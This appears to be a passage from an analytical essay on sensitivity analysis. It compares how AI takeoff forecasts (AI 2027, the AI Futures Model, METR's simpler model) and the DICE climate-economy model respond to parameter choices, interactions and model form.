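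The original simulations drew T₀ at random but used the same α and starting horizon in every run. A Sobol analysis of the inputs that varied would therefore have missed α, one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland made α uncertain in a revised version.

The objection also applies less strongly to the forecast as a whole than to the curve. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still in mid-2026, but the median was 2035, seven or eight years later than the published medians. More than half of the runs didn't use the superexponential curve, and in those runs the starting horizon strongly affected the arrival date.

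### A sensitivity test on one side of a threshold

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and assumed that scores would level off at 2.0. They reported that varying this ceiling from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference.

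The target score was 1.5, and the forecasters tested only ceilings above it. With a ceiling of 1.4, as titotal pointed out, AI would never reach the target. The forecasters replied that a high ceiling was reasonable because existing reference solutions scored 1.0 and they had reason to think much better ones were possible. That is a good argument for the range they chose, but the test provided no evidence that the ceiling was unimportant, because it included no ceilings low enough to keep AI from reaching the target.

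The simulations used Lifland and Jurkovic's own estimates of when AI would reach the target score. The fitted curve informed those estimates but was not itself an input.

### The authors' reply

Lifland and his AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the critique didn't overturn their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's typical runs.

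They defended superexponential growth by arguing that AI able to do 100-year tasks probably needs few new skills to do 1,000-year ones, whereas AI going from one-day to ten-day tasks may need many. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that ideally they would have modelled uncertainty about the function too. They also argued that a forecast has to include important factors even without data on them, and that writing down a flawed model at least lets others criticise it.

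The AI 2027 forecasters say that ruling out superexponential growth would make a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but still more than 10% likely. Their revised models put the chance at about 25–40%. The choice of growth curve therefore changes the size of the probability, but their claim that this is a serious possibility holds either way.

The available data weren't enough to determine which curve was right. METR's data had only 11 points, and titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them, each with three parameters. The fits were almost equally good, but by 2030 one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

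### Treating the choice of curve as an input

An analyst may be unsure which equation to use (model form) as well as what values its parameters, such as α, should take. To sample over model form, the analyst can add an input, F, as a switch that selects the equation. Each run first draws F, for example "exponential" or "superexponential" with a probability of one half each, then draws the parameters and uses the selected equation. AI 2027's random choice between curves was a switch of this kind.

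The first-order Sobol index of the switch is then the share of the output's variance that comes from differences between the equations' average results. If the four results in the table for the exponential and 10% curves with a starting horizon of 15 minutes are equally likely, the switch has a first-order index of 0.61, the requirement has one of 0.29, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.10. The standard deviation of the arrival date is 17 months, but an analyst who assumed the superexponential curve and varied only the requirement would find one of 4 months.

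Some inputs, such as α, appear in only one equation. The analyst can draw α in every run and ignore it when F is exponential, which guarantees that α and F interact. Other inputs appear in both equations but mean different things in each. AI Futures Project gives the example of Kokotajlo, who doubted that he could keep the same horizon requirement if he switched to an exponential trend, because the switch would change how he interpreted time horizons. In that case the requirement should have a different distribution for each value of F.

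The switch's sensitivity index also depends on the probability the analyst assigns to each equation, and an equation nobody thought of gets zero probability. To illustrate how many such equations there could be, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder will arrive range from within a year to never.

### Three stages to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 models with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It simulates a leading AI company in three stages:

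1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff.
2. AI automates "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all the company's human researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. Milestones in this stage include AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. The model counts an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

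In the first stage, the model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It then simulates how soon the company will reach that level, given its compute, its staff and AI's contributions to research. All three stages use the same equations, so takeoff speed depends partly on the inputs that determine when coding is automated.

The third stage is fastest when AI's research taste improves in a way that speeds up its own further improvement, so that each doubling of AI's effect on research takes less time than the last, even without more compute or coding ability. This depends on how much more top researchers get from each experiment than median ones, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so taste alone wouldn't sustain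 an acceleration. But in the Monte Carlo analysis, doublings get faster in 38% of runs.

The Monte Carlo analysis includes correlations, such as one between the rates at which coding ability and research taste improve. The acceleration from taste is at least as strong as AI 2027 assumed in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The model therefore links early arrival of a superhuman coder to fast takeoff. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, because a later arrival would leave more time for computing power to accumulate before takeoff.

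Lifland's runs gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. His own forecasts were 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. This is another adjustment for model form, which he made by judgement after the simulation rather than with a switch in the model.

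### Five sliders for 33 parameters

The model's website has five main sliders and puts the other parameters in an advanced section. The developers chose these five parameters because they have the largest effects on both timelines and takeoff. The developers also refer readers to what they call a basic sensitivity analysis, in which some parameters mattered much more than others.

A one-at-a-time sweep is enough for choosing the main sliders if a visitor accepts the developers' values and wants to change one number. But a visitor who uses only the main sliders leaves the other 28 parameters fixed, which is safe only if their total indices are close to zero. The developers claimed only that the five main parameters matter most, and they let visitors change the others too.

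Ranking inputs separately for timelines and takeoff would also show differences that a single list hides. An input that affects only the third stage can't change the date of the Automated Coder, so its sensitivity index for that date is zero, even if it determines how fast superintelligence follows.

Checking the hidden parameters would take little computing time. Morris screening of 33 inputs from 20 starting points takes 680 runs, and estimating Sobol indices with N = 1,000 takes 35,000. At one second per run, Morris screening would take about 11 minutes and the Sobol indices about ten hours.

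The "doubling difficulty growth factor" is an obvious parameter to give a slider. It sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. At 1 the trend is exponential, and other values make it faster or slower than exponential. The factor replaces the AI 2027 model's choice between curves with a number that any sensitivity analysis method can vary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this factor alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

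The effect of switching to an exponential trend depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's values, the switch delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. A website visitor who made the same switch from different values got a date of 2042.

### Varying one input while sampling the rest

Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, objected to a forecast depending so heavily on one poorly understood number, and built a model with eight parameters that doesn't use time horizons. Software efficiency, S, follows a version of the Jones equation:

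rate of change of S = [L/(1−f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute (α has a different meaning in the time-horizon curve). People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so L is divided by 1 − f. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it.

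Kwa's sensitivity analysis improves on an ordinary sweep with almost no extra work. For each value of an input, it gives the median year of 99% automation with all the other inputs drawn at random, so the resulting curves don't depend on a baseline. They are close to what a first-order Sobol index summarises. The two inputs with large effects are β, which measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and 1/v, which measures how much effective compute has to grow to automate more tasks. The other inputs have modest effects.

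The relative weight of labour and compute matters little. Kwa explains that both are growing quickly, labour through automation and compute through investment, so research speeds up regardless of which has the larger weight. The result could change if compute stopped growing.

Kwa also concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The median date stays before 2036 until 1/v exceeds 3.6, and it is 2034 when β is 0.9. Kwa infers that a date after 2036 requires high values of both 1/v and β. But the range for 1/v goes up to 4.2, and these dates are medians. When 1/v is 3.6, about half of the runs finish after 2036, and those runs are possible counterexamples to Kwa's claim.

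Comparing the two models tests the effect of model structure, which varying parameters within one model can't do. Kwa's model omits research taste, superexponential growth and full automation, but still gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. METR takes this as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. However, the two models aren't independent, because Kwa based the simpler model on the AI Futures Model and borrowed some of its assumptions about future compute.

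### What the new equations changed

The move from the AI 2027 model to the AI Futures Model shows how much equations can matter. With median inputs, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve or September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model predicted December 2031. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference from the earlier date roughly as follows:

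| Change | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year | Inputs |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Inputs |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Equations |
| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year | Equations |

Changes to the equations account for about three of the five years. The old model assumed, without its developers noticing, that software improvements don't get harder to find, so doubling research speed would permanently double the pace of progress. It also overestimated how much AI would help before becoming a superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. New evidence that horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters predicted accounts for 0.6 years.

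The breakdown is approximate because, if the changes interact, the delay credited to each depends on the order in which the modeller makes them.

No analysis of the old model's parameters could have revealed those three years. Sobol indices divide up only the variance that a model produces, so the old model's indices would have accounted for all of its output variance. Its Monte Carlo range had the same limitation. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old method's median date.

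A modeller can look for such errors by running the equations backwards. When titotal did this with the AI 2027 model, the model implied that AI assistance made progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI assistance over that period was 3–30%. The mismatch pointed to a problem with the equation for AI's help with research, which received the largest correction six months later.

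### From inputs to evidence in 2026

The forecasts moved in the other direction during 2026, for different reasons each time. The table gives the authors' median dates for the Automated Coder, after their own adjustments.

| Forecast | What changed | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New equations | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mainly inputs | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
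| August 2026 | Equations and some inputs | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, new data led both forecasters to shorten their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's estimate went from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, based on how impressive he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

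Together, these changes brought Kokotajlo's median forward by about a year and a half. In December, he had found that a four-month doubling time would bring the Automated Coder forward from 2034 to 2030 if the trend were exponential. The doubling time therefore seems to matter much more on the exponential curve than on the superexponential one Kokotajlo prefers, at least when the output is measured in years.

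The August update changed how the model works out what an Automated Coder requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives to time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

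time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The forecast is more sensitive to the present uplift, for which Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lower bound and an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. Changing the present uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by 31 months with a five-month doubling time, or by 22 months with a doubling time of 3.5 months.

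Each forecaster gave weights to the three methods, and the model mixed the methods' results by those weights. This is the switch described above, with three settings. For Kokotajlo, the three methods gave very similar dates, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. Because the dates agree, the switch has a small first-order index. But the methods share the rest of the model, including its projections of compute and staff, so an error there would affect all three.

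The new version also simulates the training runs needed to put software improvements to use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, adjusted his takeoff results for other things the model leaves out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that he drew a maximum takeoff length for each run from two years, five years, ten years or no limit, to allow for the automation of hardware research. With 25% probability he also set a minimum of six months, in case of bottlenecks missing from the model. Random caps are a crude substitute for equations, but an analyst could calculate a Sobol index for them like any other input.

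### An observation the model thought unlikely

The November update began with a surprising estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

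They left the equations and input distributions unchanged and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the median later, because it implied slower growth than in most of the selected runs. Five simpler extrapolations gave dates from 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with even odds of arrival before 2029.

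This update changed the inputs only indirectly, because selecting runs gives more weight to the combinations of inputs that produce a fast speed-up. The Monte Carlo filtering described earlier would show which inputs changed by comparing the selected runs with the rejected ones.

Filtering assumes that the equations are right and that the world has unusual inputs. An observation with a probability below 4% is also evidence that the equations are wrong. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model, which gave the observation a 4% chance, and 20% confident in an alternative that gave it a 30% chance. After the observation, their confidence in the model should fall to 35%. Lifland and colleagues considered errors in both the parameters and the modelling as explanations, but their preliminary analysis reached no strong conclusion. Their final forecasts are therefore judgements based on several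 methods, including the filtered model.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), published eight days later, presents a variant of the AI Futures Model that shows how much the equations still matter. The original model treats research taste as a single skill, while the variant divides it in two. One part is judging whether the gains from a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which AI can practise because the results are measurable. The other is judging whether those measured gains have real value, which is much harder to check.

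If both skills improve at the AI Futures Model's rate, the variant predicts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. Varying the original model's inputs could not have revealed this 20-month difference, because that model has only one rate for taste. In the variant, the second skill's rate is a parameter, so even a one-at-a-time sweep would detect its effect.

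## DICE: a climate and growth model analysed by both methods

None of the takeoff models above has both a one-at-a-time ranking and a full set of global indices, so they can't show how much the global indices would change the ranking. The 2007 version of DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, can, because William Nordhaus published a one-at-a-time sweep of it and other researchers later applied global methods to it.

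DICE joins an economic growth model to a simple climate model. People, capital and technology produce the world's output. Production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming destroys part of the output. A planner chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions to maximise welfare over 600 years. Economists call both DICE and GATE integrated assessment models, and GATE has the same kind of planner.

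Like a takeoff model, DICE contains a feedback loop and depends on guesses about conditions nobody has observed, such as the economic damage from 6°C of warming. Nobody can check its forecasts for 2105 yet either. But climate scientists have gathered evidence on some of its inputs, especially climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The feedback in DICE also slows warming, because warming reduces output and therefore emissions, whereas the feedback in a takeoff model speeds up AI progress.

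### Nordhaus's sweep

Nordhaus chose eight inputs on the basis of earlier studies, assigned each a mean and standard deviation by judgment, and raised them one at a time by one to six standard deviations. *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) reprints the results. The table shows some of them for the social cost of carbon in 2005 (the economic harm from emitting one more ton), which has a baseline of $28.10, and for emissions in 2105, which have a baseline of 19.1 billion tons of carbon a year.

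| Input raised | Cost, +1 SD | Cost, +2 SD | Cost, +3 SD | Emissions, +1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage coefficient | $40.99 | $53.89 | $66.80 | 19.2 |
| Climate sensitivity | $38.07 | $46.44 | $53.49 | 19.2 |
| Productivity growth | $36.07 | $48.08 | $51.21 | 31.0 |
| Population limit | $32.14 | $35.91 | $39.44 | 22.8 |
| Carbon-cycle coefficient | $29.16 | $30.32 | $31.61 | 19.1 |
| Trend in carbon intensity | $28.27 | $28.43 | $28.60 | 22.0 |
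| Backstop price | $28.10 | $28.10 | $28.10 | 19.1 |
| Fossil fuel limit | $28.10 | $28.10 | $28.10 | 19.1 |

The damage coefficient sets how much output a given amount of warming destroys, and the backstop is a technology that could replace all fossil fuels.

Even within the sweep, the ranking depends on the step size. Climate sensitivity ranks above productivity growth at one standard deviation, below it at two and above it again at three. As productivity growth increases, emissions climb to 104 billion tons at four standard deviations, then fall to 25 billion at six, perhaps because a richer world runs out of fossil fuel sooner. A tornado chart drawn at six standard deviations would rank productivity growth third for emissions instead of first.

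### The same eight inputs varied together

Anderson and colleagues first changed only the method, keeping Nordhaus's eight inputs and his probability distributions. They ranked the inputs by a moment-independent index, one of the alternatives to Sobol indices described earlier. The same three inputs ranked highest for the social cost of carbon as in Nordhaus's one-at-a-time sweep, and productivity growth again ranked highest for emissions. This suggests that Nordhaus had identified the most important of the eight inputs.

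However, the sweep had missed the interactions between inputs. Pairwise interactions accounted for 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance in emissions. The strongest one for the social cost of carbon was between productivity growth and the backstop price. In Nordhaus's sweep, the backstop price had no effect on the social cost of carbon until the sixth standard deviation, where it added one cent. A modeller who relied on the sweep would therefore have fixed the backstop price and missed this interaction.

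The strongest interaction for emissions was between the damage coefficient and climate sensitivity, though neither changed emissions by more than 3% in Nordhaus's sweep. Some of this difference probably comes from climate policy rather than the method. *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty* (Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno, 2010) reports that emissions in DICE grow by 166% this century without a climate policy and by 52% under the optimal one. The world emitted 7 or 8 billion tons in 2005, so Nordhaus's baseline of 19.1 billion tons fits only the case without a policy. In the runs by Anderson and colleagues, the planner seems to cut emissions when damages are higher, which would give the two inputs an influence they couldn't have in Nordhaus's sweep.

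### All 51 inputs

Anderson and colleagues then varied all 51 of the model's inputs by up to 10% in either direction, in 10,000 runs. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any of the five outputs they studied. The top two for the social cost of carbon were the elasticity of output with respect to capital and the damage exponent, which sets how steeply damage rises with temperature. The damage exponent ranked first for emissions. The table compares the eight inputs' ranks in Nordhaus's sweep, at one standard deviation, with their ranks among all 51.

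| Input | Cost: sweep (of 8) | Cost: global (of 51) | Emissions: sweep (of 8) | Emissions: global (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage coefficient | 1 | 5 | 4–5 | 10 |
| Climate sensitivity | 2 | 3 | 4–5 | 7 |
| Productivity growth | 3 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Population limit | 4 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Carbon-cycle coefficient | 5 | 13 | 6–8 | 21 |
| Trend in carbon intensity | 6 | 36 | 3 | 6 |
| Backstop price | 7–8 | 32 | 6–8 | 12 |
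| Fossil fuel limit | 7–8 | 26 | 6–8 | 34 |

The eight inputs rank much lower in the global analysis than in the sweep, but they mostly stay in the same order. When they are ranked only against one another, the two methods have a rank correlation of about 0.9 for both outputs. The sweep's main failure was therefore that Nordhaus left out the other 43 inputs.

The equal 10% ranges weaken this result. Anderson and colleagues chose them to represent a modeller who knows nothing yet about any input, and they got consistent results with ranges of 5% and 20%. But 10% is far too narrow for some inputs and may be too wide for others. Climate sensitivity varied only from 2.7 to 3.3°C, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C in 2007. Two inputs never varied because their baseline was zero.

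Changing every parameter by the same percentage also makes exponents look more important. At 3°C of warming, raising the damage coefficient by 10% raises damage by about 10%, while raising the exponent by 10%, from 2 to 2.2, raises it by about 25%. The exponent would outrank the coefficient on this test even if economists knew the exponent precisely. The ranking therefore shows how responsive the equations are to each parameter, but it doesn't show which uncertainty matters most.

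Productivity growth has much more influence when the input ranges are meant to reflect real uncertainty. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, a later study that varied three inputs in several models, found that productivity growth had the largest influence in most cases. Nordhaus had also run DICE 100 times with his eight inputs varying together, and the runs with more warming were the richer ones. Ackerman and colleagues attribute this to his distributions, which contained more uncertainty about economic growth than about the climate.

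### A fixed policy and 31 inputs

Butler and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, asked how the cost of a given climate policy depends on the inputs. They rewrote DICE to follow a fixed schedule of emissions cuts instead of calculating a new best policy for every run. As a check, they repeated Nordhaus's sweep for temperature and got the same ranking. They then calculated Sobol indices.

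Reed (2012), in *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model*, gives figures from an earlier conference version of this work, which used 31 inputs and more than 8 million runs. The output is the present value of the total cost of climate damage and emissions cuts. Each cell shows the first-order index followed by the total index, and a dash marks an index missing from the slides.

| Input | No early cuts | Optimal policy | CO₂ at most doubles | 2°C limit |
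|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage exponent | 11%, 59% | 11%, 45% | 10%, 34% | – |
| Climate sensitivity | 8%, 46% | 11%, 43% | 13%, 38% | 9%, 18% |
| Savings rate | 6%, 38% | 13%, 41% | 21%, 44% | 34%, 48% |
| Productivity growth | 4%, 31% | 4%, 23% | – | – |

Without early cuts, interactions involving the damage exponent account for 48% of the variance (59% minus 11%). Interactions can't account for more than 67% in total, because the first-order indices on the slide add up to 33%. Reed notes that under the 2°C policy the savings rate makes up half of the first-order total, which leaves about 32% for interactions. The variance of the same model with the same inputs can therefore come mostly from interactions or mostly from first-order effects, depending on the policy.

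Two of the top three inputs, the damage exponent and the savings rate, were not among Nordhaus's eight. The savings rate ranks this high partly because the new design treats it as an input. In the original model, the planner chooses it and could adjust it when other inputs change. The same issue would arise in comparing the Full Takeoff Model, where investment follows fixed rules, with GATE, where a planner chooses it.

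Butler and colleagues conclude that varying only a few preselected inputs can lead researchers to misclassify which inputs are important and misdirect research money. They avoid attaching probabilities to their runs, but the runs show that the best-guess baseline is a poor summary of the model. For the policy that limits carbon dioxide to a doubling, *Inaction and climate stabilization uncertainties lead to severe economic risks* reports that over 90% of the sampled input combinations cost more than the baseline's $1.2 trillion, and the worst cost over $60 trillion.

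The indices also made the researchers suspicious of DICE itself, because climate damages depended less on the climate and carbon-cycle inputs than they thought reasonable. Reed's closing points include the question "Should climate matter more?"

Miftakhova (2019), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Climate Policies*, analysed DICE using polynomial chaos expansion, which takes less computation. The analyst fits a polynomial with uncorrelated terms to a limited number of runs. The squared coefficients add up to the variance, and grouping the terms by the inputs they contain gives the Sobol indices. Miftakhova found that only an analysis that was both global and comprehensive gave a trustworthy picture of the uncertainty. She also found that the results agreed with what economists had already derived analytically, provided the analyst treated the model's structure carefully. The journal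 version, *Global sensitivity analysis for optimal climate policies*, appeared in 2021.

This could make a global analysis of GATE more practical. A quadratic polynomial in 40 inputs has 861 coefficients, so a few thousand runs might be enough, compared with 42,000 for the matrix scheme. Polynomials fit smooth outputs well but thresholds badly, which would be a problem for questions such as whether software progress explodes.

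### Why the damage inputs interact

The equation for damage explains much of the interaction. If T is the warming in degrees, DICE calculates:

share of output lost = aT^N / (1 + aT^N)

The damage coefficient a is 0.002838 and the exponent N is 2 by default. Changing T and N gives these losses:

| Exponent | 2°C | 3°C | 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 19% | 79% |

Starting from 3°C and an exponent of 2, doubling the warming adds 7 percentage points to the loss, doubling the exponent adds 16, and doubling both adds 76. A policy that holds warming near 2°C keeps the model in the first column, where the exponent has little effect on the loss, so it makes sense that Reed's interactions shrink under the strictest policy.

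Ackerman and colleagues ran DICE on a grid of climate sensitivities and damage exponents. With an exponent of 2 or 3 and no climate policy, average consumption never fell below its starting level of about $6,600 a person, even at a climate sensitivity of 10, which they treat as the 99th percentile. With an exponent of 4 or 5, consumption eventually collapsed as climate sensitivity rose. Varying climate sensitivity alone, with the exponent at its default, would therefore show no effect on whether consumption falls below its starting level.

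A sweep would have worked much better for a different output, the time the optimal policy takes to eliminate emissions, because each input has a clear effect on it by itself. The default time is 200 years. A climate sensitivity of 10 shortens it to somewhat over a century, an exponent of 4 or 5 to a century or less, and both together to 30 years or less.

A Monte Carlo average can also obscure the worst combinations of parameters. Ackerman and colleagues drew 500,000 combinations, and the lowest consumption in each run averaged $6,610, only $10 below the default. They also acknowledge that their distribution for the exponent was arbitrary, since there is essentially no evidence about it. Modellers of AI takeoff have similarly little evidence about the effective FLOP gap.

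### The Stern Review

The most public argument about sensitivity analysis in this field concerned the *Stern Review*, a 2006 report for the British government that called for strong early action on emissions. The Review used the PAGE model, while Nordhaus used DICE and recommended a modest carbon tax. Much of the difference came from the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Stern used 1.4% a year and Nordhaus about 5%. At Stern's rate, $1,000 of damage in a hundred years is worth $249 today, and at Nordhaus's, less than $8. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes Nordhaus's complaint that the Review's radical conclusions came from "an extreme assumption about discounting".

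In 2007, Stern and three co-authors published further sensitivity tests in a paper whose title called the case for strong action robust. One test fixed PAGE's damage exponent at 3, which raised the estimated damage by 23% of world output. Saltelli and d'Hombres replied in 2010 with *Sensitivity analysis didn't help*. According to Anderson and colleagues, Saltelli and d'Hombres argued that the tests couldn't support anyone's conclusions because everyone in the dispute had varied one input at a time.

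The criticism also applied to Stern's opponents. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) restates it, saying that both sides took very uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, at face value and stretched a cost-benefit analysis over two centuries. Both therefore appeared to be using models to promote positions they already held.

The Review can reasonably be defended. Its main results came from a Monte Carlo analysis that varied PAGE's inputs together, including the damage exponent, so the one-at-a-time criticism applies to the later tests but not to the original range of outcomes. The discount rate is also partly an ethical choice about how much future people count. Someone who thinks they count equally is not unsure of the right value in the way a scientist is unsure of climate sensitivity, so drawing the rate at random would mix ethical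 disagreement with scientific uncertainty.

Ackerman and colleagues' results also support Stern's conclusion, though not his method. They kept Nordhaus's discount rate, and the optimal policy in DICE still included rapid emissions cuts when the damage exponent was high enough. The case for strong early action therefore doesn't depend on a low discount rate, which people could easily miss if they argued about one input at a time.

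Still, a one-at-a-time test was enough to find a possible counterexample to the claim of robustness, since it showed that the recommendation depended heavily on Nordhaus's discount rate. The remaining dispute was over whether his value was acceptable. A Sobol index would have measured how much the discount rate mattered, but couldn't have settled that dispute.

### What carries over to takeoff models

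Judging by the DICE results, a global analysis of a takeoff model with the same inputs and ranges might not change which parameters rank highest. The compute needed for AGI would probably stay near the top of Davidson's list. The larger risk is that a one-at-a-time analysis understates the parameters near the bottom. In DICE, the backstop price had no swing but took part in the strongest interaction, so parameters outside Davidson's top seven could also have strong interactions.

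Adding inputs changed the DICE ranking more than changing the method did. Omitted inputs are therefore a greater concern for an analysis that concentrates on a short list, such as the five main sliders of the AI Futures Model, than for Davidson's sweep, which started from a much longer one. In DICE, Nordhaus varied the coefficient next to the damage exponent but left the exponent itself fixed. The steady decline in returns to research in Davidson and Houlden's model is a similar fixed assumption and could be overlooked in the same way.

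The DICE studies can't show how large the interactions in a takeoff model would be. In DICE alone, the share due to interactions ranged from about a third to at least 48% as the policy changed. Takeoff models could well have larger interactions, since their feedback speeds growth up, but their reported outputs are often dates or ratios, which can behave more additively than costs do.

The studies also do not test whether DICE is right about the climate or the economy. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues quote a warning that a sensitivity analysis measures the sensitivity of a parameter in the equation, "not the sensitivity of the parameter in nature". With more than 8 million runs, Butler and colleagues could estimate precisely how much the damage exponent affects DICE's results, but there was still almost no evidence about what the exponent should be.
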